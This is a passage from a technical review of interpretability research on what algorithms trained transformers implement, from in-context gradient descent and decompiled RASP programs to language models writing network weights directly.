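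The analysis also identifies two flaws in the trained network. Its step size is suited to the prompt length it trained on, so with one-dimensional inputs and training prompts of ten pairs, it recovers only 1/1.2, or 83%, of w even from an infinitely long test prompt. It also fails when the input distribution changes. If every x in a long prompt doubles, every y doubles too, so Σ y_i x_i quadruples and the inferred w is about four times too large. In experiments, larger transformers with softmax handled such changes better, which suggests that they use a different method.

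Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, gave the network a scratchpad so that it could take several steps. The network must output w itself. It writes w₁, then w₂, and so on, taking one more gradient step through the same layer with each new token. Without a scratchpad, one layer can do no better than a single gradient step, and its error is of order d²/n. With about log d steps, the error shrinks to a small inverse power of d.

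They proved that gradient flow gets close to this construction. In experiments with 20 pairs, ten-dimensional inputs and random starting weights, the trained matrices had the constructed pattern up to a scale factor. Small errors in the written steps don't build up, and the network can usefully take more steps than it saw in training. But the training data contained the correct result of every gradient step, so the theorem shows that a transformer can learn gradient descent from demonstrations, much like Shaw and colleagues' networks trained on traces. It doesn't show that a network trained only on answers would learn it.

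Gatmiry and colleagues had covered that case in 2024 with a looped linear transformer, but the final error they could guarantee was higher than a single step's. Huang, Wang and Lee improved the guarantee enough that the loop's error is lower. *Dynamical Behaviors of the Gradient Flows for In-Context Learning* (2024) points out that convergence results for looped attention need restrictive assumptions about the data and starting weights, and describes training in general settings as an open question.

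*Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer proof that keeps softmax but changes the task. A one-layer transformer learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" that averages certain positions and applies a matrix to the result. Such teachers include a convolution layer with average pooling and a simple graph network. Gradient descent recovers both the teacher's matrix and its choice of positions, and after T steps the remaining loss is proportional to 1/T. The key-query weights keep growing, roughly as log T, as softmax gets closer to the teacher's exact selection.

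They also used part of an image classifier as the teacher. The transformer learned the right positions except at the edges of the images, where the patches were mostly blank and the data contained nothing to learn from. But the teacher stays the same in every example, so this isn't in-context learning.

| Proof | Network | Starting weights | Training targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Frei and Bartlett | One layer, linear attention | Zero outside the blocks the construction uses, and balanced within them | Answers |
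| Huang, Wang and Lee | One layer, linear attention, scratchpad | Zero outside those blocks, with one weight fixed throughout | Every gradient step |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | One layer, softmax over positions only | All zero | The teacher's outputs |

All three proofs assume Gaussian inputs and unlimited training examples. The sample-complexity bounds for C-RASP account for the number of examples, but not for gradient descent. The first two proofs also start training with every weight the construction doesn't need set to zero, which requires knowing the construction in advance. Von Oswald and colleagues' experiments started from ordinary small random weights, so the special starting point probably matters more for the proofs than for the outcome of training.

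### Softmax, depth and Newton's method

A single softmax head does worse than one gradient step. For small scores s, e^s is roughly 1 + s, and the 1 adds an unwanted constant to every attention weight. A second head can subtract that constant, and von Oswald and colleagues found this cancellation in a trained two-head layer. Even so, the layer had trouble matching gradient descent.

With more layers, a different algorithm may fit better. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained GPT-2-style models with softmax and read out a prediction after every layer. The predictions improved much faster than gradient descent allows and closely followed iterative Newton's method, which builds up the matrix inverse that least squares needs. In the example above, the sum of x² is 5, so the method has to find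 1/5. It replaces each guess m with 2m − 5m²:

0.1 → 0.15 → 0.1875 → 0.1992

The relative error is squared at each step, going from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. Gradient descent instead multiplies the error by a fixed factor at each step. That factor was 1/4 in the example, but it is close to 1 when the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. Such inputs slow gradient descent badly but barely affected the trained transformers.

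Fu and colleagues also constructed a transformer that uses one layer per Newton iteration, plus a few extra layers. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that uses two layers per iteration but needs only linear attention. The trained models advanced by about three iterations in each middle layer, so they can't be running Fu and colleagues' exact construction. The evidence also comes from the models' predictions, not their weights. The two hypotheses are also more similar than they sound. Von Oswald and colleagues note that GD++ resembles a crude approximation of the same inverse that Newton's method approximates, and later work found a variant of gradient descent that converges as fast as Newton's method.

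### Do pretrained language models do this?

The networks in these experiments train only on regression prompts, whereas language models train on ordinary text and acquire in-context learning as a by-product. Dai and colleagues argued in 2023 that this in-context learning amounts to implicit fine-tuning by gradient descent. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that a construction doesn't show what pretraining produces, and tested the claim on Meta's LLaMA-7B.

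They also argue that the construction is much sparser than real models. At LLaMA's size, the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while the real ones are far denser. This is weak evidence, because a change of coordinates in the residual stream would fill in the zeros without changing the algorithm. Their argument about the output matrix is better. The constructed matrix contains the factor η/N, where N is the number of examples, so fixed weights have the right scale for only one value of N.

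The order of the examples gives a stronger test, because full-batch gradient descent ignores it. When Shen and colleagues shuffled eight examples in a news classification prompt, LLaMA's output probabilities changed. This rules out exact equivalence with full-batch gradient descent, but not with gradient descent that processes examples one at a time.

Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples, and the two changed the model's outputs differently. This counts more against Dai and colleagues' claim than against von Oswald and colleagues' construction, which updates a small linear model implicit in the activations rather than the language model's weights. Shen and colleagues left the equivalence as an open hypothesis. *Learning without training* (2025) still lists it as a prominent hypothesis, and notes that work on standard transformers has mostly used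 prompts made of input-output pairs, a format that is rare in ordinary text.

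## What programs are found inside trained transformers

For in-context regression, researchers already had a construction and compared trained weights with it. Decompiling means trying to recover a program from trained weights without knowing in advance what the program will be. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites work from the 1990s that applied this idea to recurrent networks, grouping a network's internal vectors into states and describing the network as a finite-state machine.

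The Tracr compiler gives each variable its own dimensions, which makes its models easier to decompile. Huang and colleagues developed a method for ordinary transformers, which lack this layout, and recovered a majority program from a small trained network.

### Rewriting weights as a program

The method translates a GPT-2-style network into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that uses softmax instead of all-or-nothing selection. A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold the token and the position as one-hot vectors.

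In the first layer, the residual stream is E·token + P·pos, where E and P are the network's embedding matrices. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so it expands into four terms, one for each pairing of token and position. The token–token term is

tokenᵀ (Eᵀ Qᵀ K E) token

where Q and K are the query and key matrices. The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, so a person can look up how strongly a "b" attends to an "a". The original weights have no such labels. In later layers, the translation creates a separate variable for every path by which information could have arrived.

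The translation is exact only if layer normalization is linear. Layer normalization normally divides each vector by that vector's own standard deviation, an operation that can't be split into separate paths. The method divides by a learned constant instead, and it works only if this change barely affects the network's behaviour.

The resulting program grows exponentially with depth. With four heads, it is 56 lines long for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 lines long for a four-layer network.

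The next step is therefore to prune. Every connection gets a gate, and an optimiser closes as many gates as it can while keeping the output close to the original network's. A connection with a closed gate carries a learned constant instead of its usual signal. Pruning starts with whole heads and MLP layers, then moves to single paths and single terms of the attention scores, so the full program never has to be written out.

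Finally, the method tries to replace each remaining matrix or MLP with a named primitive, such as `k == q` for "attend to the same token". This worked for 34% of the `select` operations but only 19% of the MLP operations. People had to interpret the rest from plots.

An extraction counts as successful if the program and the network agree on at least 90% of inputs, where agreeing on an input means making the same prediction at every position scored during training. The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, but the comparison covers inputs of up to 150.

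### Which networks gave up a program

The table shows the 11 algorithmic tasks, with the best result on long inputs among the networks the researchers kept.

| Task | Accuracy at lengths 101–150 | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100% | Yes |
| Three interleaved majorities | 97.9% | Yes |
| Most frequent token | 99.7% | Yes |
| Sort | 100% | Yes |
| Count from a to b | 99.3% | Yes |
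| Copy, no repeated tokens | 99.1% | Yes |
| Copy, no repeated pairs of tokens | 99.8% | Yes |
| Reverse, no repeated tokens | 99.6% | Yes |
| Parity | 63.2% | No |
| Copy, only two different tokens | 0% | No |
| Binary addition | 0% | No |

For five of the eight successful tasks, the researchers also kept a network that scored 100% at training lengths but failed on longer inputs. None of those five networks yielded a program.

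The pattern was weaker for 17 regular languages. The method recovered programs for nine of the 14 languages on which networks generalized, and for none of the other three. For brackets of one type with limited nesting, it succeeded at depths 2, 4 and 12 but failed at depth 3, even though the depth-3 network was perfect on long strings.

People had already written some of the recovered programs. For copying without repeated tokens, one head stores each position's previous token. A second head finds the position whose stored token equals the current one and copies the token at that position. Hattie Zhou and colleagues had proposed this program for the task, and every operation in it matched a named primitive. The sorting program resembles their one-line version, with attention that favours the smallest token larger than the current one. If no token is larger, attention spreads out, which causes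 the MLP layer to end the output.

### A bracket program beside the textbook one

The program for depth 4 is short. With clearer names, and without a line that copies a variable unchanged, it is:

```
shares  = aggregate(everything, token)
scores  = elementwise(shares)
allowed = sigmoid(scores)
```

The head attends evenly to all tokens so far, which gives the share of each kind of token. The MLP layer then determines which symbols may come next. Here are its rules beside the ones a programmer would write in C-RASP:

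| Next symbol | Textbook rule | Extracted rule |
|---|---|---|
| "(" | open − close < 4 | share of "(" − share of ")" < 4 × share of start token |
| ")" | open > close | share of "(" > share of ")" |
| End of string | open = close | share of "(" = share of ")" |

After "(()", the start token has a share of 1/4, "(" has 1/2 and ")" has 1/4. The shares of "(" and ")" differ by 1/4, which is less than 4 × 1/4, so another "(" may follow. A ")" may follow too, but the string can't end yet.

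The two programs differ mainly in their units. Attention produces shares instead of counts, so the network uses the start token's share to represent "one bracket". Earlier C-RASP code for brackets also checked whether the string had become invalid, but this network received only valid strings and didn't need that check. The extracted rules come from plots of the MLP layer's response to 11 sample inputs, so they are an interpretation of the layer and don't prove how it behaves on every input. At depths 2 and 12, the networks gave opening and closing brackets different attention weights, which led to more complicated versions of the same algorithm.

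### Does a failed extraction mean there is no program?

Huang and colleagues take the failures to mean that transformers which don't generalize probably don't contain a short program, but they accept that the method can miss a program that is there.

The matching criterion makes some failures hard to interpret. If a network follows a simple rule up to 50 tokens and behaves erratically after that, a program that states the rule will disagree with the network on long inputs, so the extraction fails. The researchers tested this with six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate at training lengths but poor at longer ones. When they compared only inputs of up to 50 tokens, three of the six became decompilable. The other three still matched on almost no inputs once layer normalization was made linear.

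Layer normalization explains the five failures among networks that did generalize. One of the five languages involved has no C-RASP program, so a failure there fits the theory. But depth-3 brackets have an obvious C-RASP program, the depth-4 program with the 4 changed to a 3. The network may run that program in a way that depends on normalization, or it may do something else.

The researchers also pruned the networks they could not decompile, leaving normalization intact, and most still needed a large share of their connections. This suggests that these networks' computations are more tangled, although an algorithm spread redundantly over many heads would also look dense.

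Retraining with ten random seeds per task also weakened the link between decompilability and generalization. All ten networks for copying without repeated pairs generalized, but only seven were decompilable. For interleaved majorities, none of the ten reached 90% on long inputs, but two were decompilable. A recovered program is therefore good evidence about how a network works, while a failed extraction shows only that this procedure found no short program that matched at every tested length.

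### Bracket matching without a stack

Counting isn't enough to check strings with several types of bracket, because "[(])" has the right counts but is invalid. Programmers solve this with a stack, a list of the brackets still open. The natural equivalent in a transformer is a head that attends from each position to the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had seen such attention patterns in trained networks.

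Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers on strings with two bracket types, up to four levels deep and under 28 tokens long. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns usually looked nothing like a stack. These patterns also varied greatly with the random seed. Across 40 seeds, the average squared difference between two networks' attention patterns was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on the positional encoding, compared with 2.85 for patterns drawn at random.

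The networks can differ this much because matched brackets only need to cancel out. Take "[()()" and suppose that the first layer has already worked out each bracket's type and depth. If every ")" contributes the exact opposite of its "(" to the second layer's sum, only the "[" is left, so the next closing bracket must be "]". For two-layer networks with such a first layer, and under some technical conditions, Wen and colleagues proved that optimal prediction at every length requires

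e^(s_open) · v_open + e^(s_close) · v_close = 0

for each matching pair, where s is the attention score and v is the value vector with its mean subtracted. This restricts attention and values together, so many attention patterns are possible with suitable values. Even attention works, and networks restricted to it were more than 99% accurate.

The trained networks satisfied this condition only roughly, and they did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 tokens. Networks that came closer to satisfying it generalized better. Penalizing networks for changing their answer when a balanced string was placed in front of the input brought them closer to the condition and improved generalization. How well the pairs cancelled was therefore a useful guide to performance on long strings, and a head can make them cancel without looking like a stack.

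They also proved that two large transformers can share any single weight matrix and still compute different functions, so conclusions drawn from one matrix or one attention pattern can be unreliable. This concern applies less to D-RASP, which follows information through the whole network.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition gives a clearer example of two algorithms for one function. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer networks to add modulo 59. The networks usually placed each number a on circles, at the point

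(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k

Earlier work by Nanda and colleagues had found networks that add the two angles using trigonometric identities. This is the clock algorithm, and its score for a candidate answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct sum. The clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of the two inputs, and attention can do this.

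When Zhong and colleagues fixed attention so that it always weighted both numbers equally, the network learned another method. It averages the two points, which gives

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of this midpoint depends only on a + b, apart from a possible flip to the opposite side. Every sum therefore has its own pair of opposite "pizza slices", and the network works out which pair the midpoint is in. This needs an absolute value, which ReLU units compute easily, and no multiplication of the inputs. The score becomes

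|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the algorithm unreliable when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The trained network compensated by using several circles with different values of k, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle weren't opposite on another. With one circle it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

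On each of the three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, and the clock formula about 75%. As network width and attention strength varied, the learned algorithm switched abruptly between the two. The training data were the same throughout, so knowing the task and the data isn't enough to predict which algorithm a network will learn.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes how different the two kinds of network are. In both, neurons respond to evenly spaced numbers. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to a may also respond to a + 4 and a − 4. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and several groups together single out one. The paper describes this as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies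 a number from its remainders after several divisions. Networks can share this general plan and still differ in how they carry out each step, so the two accounts are compatible.

### One network, several explanations

Clock and pizza networks are different networks, but a single network may also fit several explanations, which is a harder problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check exhaustively, including one with two hidden layers of three units each that computed the XOR of two bits.

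They searched for explanations in two ways:

- *Circuit first.* They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, they could label the units of each one as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways.
- *Algorithm first.* They took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's variables should. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

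Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the other search. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree about the algorithm, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. The circuit-first test also checks only whether a subnetwork works alone, not whether the full network relies on it. Gupta and colleagues address this gap with a training penalty for components outside the intended circuit. Still, both candidate algorithms matched perfectly, which is a problem for methods that propose an algorithm and then look for it.

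D-RASP extractions were fairly stable across different pruning penalties. For 10 of 21 networks, every run that passed the 90% test gave the same program, and for 17, every run gave a smaller or larger version of the same computation graph. However, every run used the same search and preference for short programs, so a different method might find another explanation. Networks trained with different seeds also sometimes gave different programs. For example, the seven decompilable networks for copying without repeated pairs gave four different programs.

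### Training a transformer that is already a program

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoid decompiling by restricting the network before training to forms that translate directly into Python. Every variable has its own dimensions, as in Tracr. Each ordinary head reads one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values. A table assigns each query value exactly one key value, and the head copies from the nearest position with that key. Other heads count matches, and MLP layers act as lookup tables.

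Gradient descent can't adjust such all-or-nothing choices directly, so training starts with mixtures of the options and gradually sharpens them until each choice is nearly certain. The most likely options then become the program.

One of these networks learned to look up which number had followed a letter earlier in the input. Its program used the same two steps as the copying program above, but its rule for finding the previous position was a list of cases, which mapped position 9 to position 0 instead of 8. A readable program may therefore still be a list of special cases that fails on longer inputs.

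Friedman and colleagues report that their networks performed about as well as standard transformers of similar size. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) measures how often the whole answer was right. The table gives the best results from 48 configurations with five seeds each.

| Task | Correct tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% |
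| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Ranking tokens by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Better training data raised the score on addition to 76.30% and on addition with hints to 84.22%, so the restrictions weren't the only cause of the low scores. But making the choices discrete can greatly reduce accuracy. Partway through one addition run, the network with mixed choices got 90.50% of answers right, while the program extracted from it at that point got 14.16%.

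Readable code made errors easier to find. The histogram program failed on seven copies of "4", although its test score was perfect. It counted the copies correctly but couldn't output "7", because no training example had needed that answer. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks, all five were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols.

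The ranking program was harder to understand. It counted correctly but chose each answer by adding up many learned weights, and one correct count shifted the total towards the wrong token. The researchers could explain individual mistakes but couldn't recover the ranking algorithm as a whole.

A later design in *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) also sharpens choices during training and extends extraction to tasks with continuous intermediate values.

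### Larger models

The D-RASP experiments used networks with at most four layers, each trained on one task. By the same line count, GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, would become a program of more than 10³² lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing out the full program, and other researchers have fine-tuned language models to work with linear normalization with little loss in performance. The greater obstacle is probably that language models learn grammar, facts and many tasks at once. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program but may contain short programs for particular tasks. The two-step copying program is one candidate, because researchers have found pairs of heads that work this way, called induction heads, in language models.

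Friedman and colleagues also trained their restricted networks to classify texts and to pick out names, but each network was small and built for a single task.

Sun and Toneva applied their score for whether two networks share an algorithm to pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They also used it to compare how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher when the next token was a closing bracket or sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar, but not when it was an article or a preposition. This suggests that GPT-2 uses some of the same computation for both tasks, but it doesn't show what that computation is.

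## Networks whose weights are written by language models

An AI research agent had designed the smallest known adder before Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at MIT reported a more general ability on 2 November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, they showed that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could write out every weight of a network that plays a simple video game. They call this weight-space programming.

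Their experiments cover very different networks, many of them multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no attention. The table draws partly on a breakdown by the software developer Matthew Honnibal in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026).

| Networks | Type | Weights | What Astra did | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four trained game players | MLP | 17,000 | Named each game | None |
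| Three trained shape generators | MLP | 24,000 | Named each shape | None |
| New players for three games | MLP | 20,486 | Wrote every weight | None |
| Character-level language models | Transformer | 7.2 million | Named the language and found copying heads | Python |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Transformer | 0.8 billion | Edited 0.016% of the weights | Python, and running the model |

The networks that Astra wrote without tools were therefore small MLPs, and the transformers were ones it only analysed or edited.

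### A Breakout player

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of a 10 × 10 grid to keep a ball in play as it bounces around and breaks bricks. Astra got the game's source code and had to return all the weights in a single reply. The MIT network scored 517.

A team at the Alan Turing Institute began a replication the next day, reported in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026). Astra wrote three networks for them, which scored 514, 550 and 307. To check that Astra wasn't recalling a network from its training data, the team also asked it for networks to play a mirrored and an upside-down version of the game. These networks averaged 515, while a network written for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version.

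Astra's network uses only six of the 32 units in its first layer. Two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are non-zero, and the weights look nothing like those of a network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

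| | Written by Astra | Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | Trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights | 4% | 6% | Nearly all |
| Median size | 10 | 30 | 0.08 |
| Largest | 1,000 | 108 | Below 9 |

With weights this large, a unit is either fully on or fully off, as in the hand-set adders. Goworek and colleagues suspected that Astra had planned a program and translated it into weights, so they asked two agents, one running Opus 5.5 and the other Astra, to translate the weights back into a program. The agents could analyse the weights in Python but were told not to run the network. Both wrote Python code that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The researchers didn't report the same test on the PPO network, so the result doesn't show that agents can decompile trained networks.

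Earlier language models could write a program that played the game, but they could not write the weights of a network that played it nearly as well. Claude Opus 5 wrote a Python player that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31.

The PPO network in the MIT comparison scored 25 on Breakout after 500 million training steps, which is a weak baseline. Goworek and colleagues cite other researchers whose tuned PPO reached about 679 on the same game, although the set-ups may differ. The comparison therefore doesn't show that written weights play Breakout better than trained ones can.

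### Handwritten digits

Nobody knows a short rule for reading handwriting, whereas a few lines of code can play Breakout well. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that classifies 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. Astra saw none of the images and again had to answer in one reply without tools.

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written by Astra (average of three) | 49.6% |
| Template: choose the digit whose average image is closest | 82.0% |
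| Same architecture as Astra's, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra's networks tested broad regions of the image for strokes, loops and bars, and compared the results with several imagined versions of each digit. They recognised most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s.

The architecture isn't the obstacle. If μ_d is the average image of digit d, the template method picks the d with the highest value of

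2μ_d·x − |μ_d|²

This takes a single matrix, and the score has the same form as the one N8python's adder uses to choose its output digit. Astra lacked the ten average images, which contain 7,840 numbers in total. These numbers depend on how people write, so someone has to measure them, whereas the rules of Breakout fit in a prompt. The test shows the limit of compiling a known rule, but not how well Astra would do if it could study the images.

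### Transformers written from scratch

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write small GPT-style transformers. In each run, an agent sets the weights in Python, sees the network's accuracy on 200 examples, and revises the weights or the architecture. It repeats this 30 to 50 times and is not allowed to train anything.

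The researchers chose 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication and sorting. All 26 runs with Opus 5.5 ended with a network that was 100% accurate on 2,000 new examples. The agents usually reached that accuracy early and spent the remaining rounds removing parameters. The smallest perfect networks had a median of 166 parameters with Opus 5.5, 41,600 with Sonnet 5.5 and 100,000 with Haiku 5.5.

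Most of these networks implement textbook algorithms. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers A and B, one network repeatedly replaces them with |A − B| and the smaller of the two. For 12 and 18, this gives

(12, 18) → (6, 12) → (6, 6) → (0, 6) → (6, 0)

and the answer is 6. A block of three ReLU units performs one step, and the network repeats it 1,000 times, which is exactly what the pair 999 and 1 needs.

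A fresh session of Opus 5.5 could rebuild each algorithmic network from a description of at most 200 words, and the rebuilt networks were also 100% accurate. They had on average 1.7 times as many parameters as the originals, while sessions without the description built networks with about 2,000 times as many. The descriptions therefore seem to capture how the originals work.

On language tasks, which have no known algorithm, the written transformers did worse. They beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer on three of four tasks but failed to recognise paraphrases. The best one for judging whether a film review is positive has a unit for each of 1,515 handwritten word patterns, and an attention head that finds an earlier negation and reverses any praise after it. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) examined 21 of the language-task transformers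 and found that 99% of their parameters were exactly zero and 95% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two.

A transformer may not be a good choice for written weights. Engineers favour transformers because they train well and run fast on graphics processors. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (Ok and Lee, 2026) let a language model design the architecture, and its design was a table with one fact per row. The table was more accurate than the best released transformer whose weights the same language model had written, and it had about 1/1,800 as many parameters. Pretrained language models were still more accurate than either.

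### Proving that a written network is exact

*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) gives proofs that networks Claude wrote from plain-language specifications are correct on every input. Correct answers on two thousand test inputs would not prove this. The networks are MLPs and convolutional, recurrent and graph networks, and none are transformers.

The proofs must also rule out rounding errors, which 32-bit arithmetic avoids for whole numbers up to 2²⁴. Suppose that a unit's inputs and weights are whole numbers, and that the sizes of all the terms it adds come to at most 2²⁴ in total. Then no partial sum needs rounding, whatever the order of addition. If this holds for every unit, running the network on every possible input is a proof. (The same argument works for short binary fractions.)

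Some networks have too many possible inputs to test every one. One network validates 16-digit card numbers, of which there are 10¹⁶, but its running sums can reach only 145 different states, so it is enough to test those states, which takes 0.1 seconds.

Twelve of the 15 networks passed, one of them after a correction. Claude had written a constant in the day-of-the-week network as 4 instead of 5, so every date came out one day off. The proofs also show where a network stops working. A shortest-path network stores 4,096 minus the distance at each node, so it can't represent longer distances. The researchers predicted that with edges of length 5 it would first fail at the 820th edge, 4,100 from the start, and it did.

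Claude then wrote networks for 30 new specifications with randomly generated details. The researchers proved that 25 of the first attempts were exact. The other five computed taxes and were at most 11 cents off when tested on every whole-dollar amount up to $2 million.

### Training the same architectures

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained several of the architectures with gradient descent, after tuning the learning rate, width and weight decay. The written networks score 100% on every task in this table:

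| Task | Training data | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Check card numbers | 10 million numbers | 49–51% (guessing: 50%) |
| Day of the week in other centuries | 1900–2099 | 7–15% (guessing: 14%) |
| Read Roman numerals from 1,000 up | 1–999 | 0% |
| Distances in 30 × 30 mazes | Small mazes | Below 0.2% |
| Add 8-bit numbers | 1% of the possible inputs | 42–55% |
| Detect check in chess | 20,000 positions | 89% |
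| Route network packets | 3,000 packets | 98% |
| Check completed Sudoku grids | Fresh grids throughout | 100% |

Claude read the rule, but the trained networks saw only examples, so the table's results reflect both information missing from the examples and gradient descent's failure to find solutions.

Two theorems address the first two failures. The calendar network has separate inputs for different century digits, and some of these are always 0 in dates from 1900 to 2099. The gradient for a weight contains its input as a factor:

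gradient for the weight from input k to unit i = (error signal at unit i) × x_k

If x_k is always 0, the gradient for its weight is also 0, so the weight keeps its random starting value, except for any shrinking by weight decay. Training on more dates from the same two centuries can't change that. The unused rules in Shaw and colleagues' Sum + Modulo program had the same problem.

Giving the network the century as a single number, an input that is active during training, didn't help. Accuracy was only 0.6–2.9%, probably because many possible calendars fit two centuries of dates. The second part of the theorem covers a similar problem with functions such as tax schedules. If two schedules agree up to $500,000 and differ above it, no learner trained only on incomes up to that amount can get both right.

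The other theorem is about the Luhn checksum, which card numbers use to catch typing errors. It doubles every other digit, adds the digits of any two-digit result, and requires the sum of all the resulting digits to be divisible by 10. In the number 59, the 5 becomes 10 and then 1, and 1 + 9 = 10, so the number is valid. Changing any one digit makes a valid number invalid. If you know 15 digits of a random 16-digit number, the chance that it is valid is still exactly one in ten, so, as with parity, seeing only some of the digits doesn't help predict the answer.

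Now consider all the checksums that double some other set of positions. If two of them differ at m positions and agree on at least one, their covariance is

0.05 × 0.2^m

compared with a variance of 0.09 for each. For m = 8 the covariance is about 0.0000001. The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever checksum labelled the data. As with parity over a hidden subset, the argument concerns finding the right member of a family. The experiment used one fixed checksum, so the failure is consistent with the theorem but doesn't follow from it.

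The researchers originally claimed that gradient descent couldn't learn the Sudoku rule, but withdrew the claim when better tuning gave 100% accuracy. The other failures in the table haven't been proved unavoidable, so better training might fix some of them too.

### Can training improve written weights?

Lehmann tested this with 20 unpublished games in the style of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Language models read each game's source code and wrote a player, which Lehmann then tested on levels they hadn't seen. These are the results of the four strongest language models, which could revise their players after feedback:

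| Player | Success on new levels |
|---|---|
| Python program | 97–100% |
| Network designed and written by the language model | 68–90% |
| Weights written for a fixed network | 33–56% |

The fixed network scored at most 11% when trained on the levels shown to the language models. Again, the language models had been given the rules, while the network was trained only on examples. The same network reached 90% when its training included the test levels, so its architecture could represent a solution.

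The networks that the language models designed were hard to train. Astra's architectures solved 89% of the test episodes with Astra's weights, but only 1% when trained from random weights. Many had no gradient at the start of training because their units worked as hard switches.

Starting training from the written weights didn't work either. In the fixed network, standard PPO reduced success from 50% to 1%. Random noise one ten-millionth the typical weight size reduced it from 51% to 31%, mostly by disturbing weights that had been exactly zero. Saldyt and Kambhampati's compiled graph networks lost much less accuracy in training. When asked, Astra could write weights that tolerated about 10,000 times more noise, but PPO's first update still eliminated most of their success. Lehmann notes that the games reward only a completed level, which makes them a poor test of whether writing and training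 can be combined.

### Exact modules attached to a language model

Written weights can also sit beside trained ones, as in the processors compiled into Qwen3.5. Papailiopoulos, who runs the addition contest, had Claude Code write small modules for frozen Qwen3 models. *Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent reads the model's mistakes, looks for a pattern that a small program could fix, writes that program as weights, and keeps the module if the score rises. Until a module is needed, it stays off and the model's output is identical to the original's.

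One module is an exact calculator, which raised accuracy on multiplying four- and five-digit numbers from near zero to 100%. Others track the state of a puzzle or enforce instructions about the form of an answer. On Qwen3-0.6B, Papailiopoulos compared the modules with reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | Model alone | Modules only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 41% | 55% | 54% | 60% |
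| IFEval (following instructions) | 13% | 35% | 46% | 48% |

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, reinforcement learning reached 68% without modules and 80% with them. Adding eight modules after ordinary reinforcement learning gave 83%.

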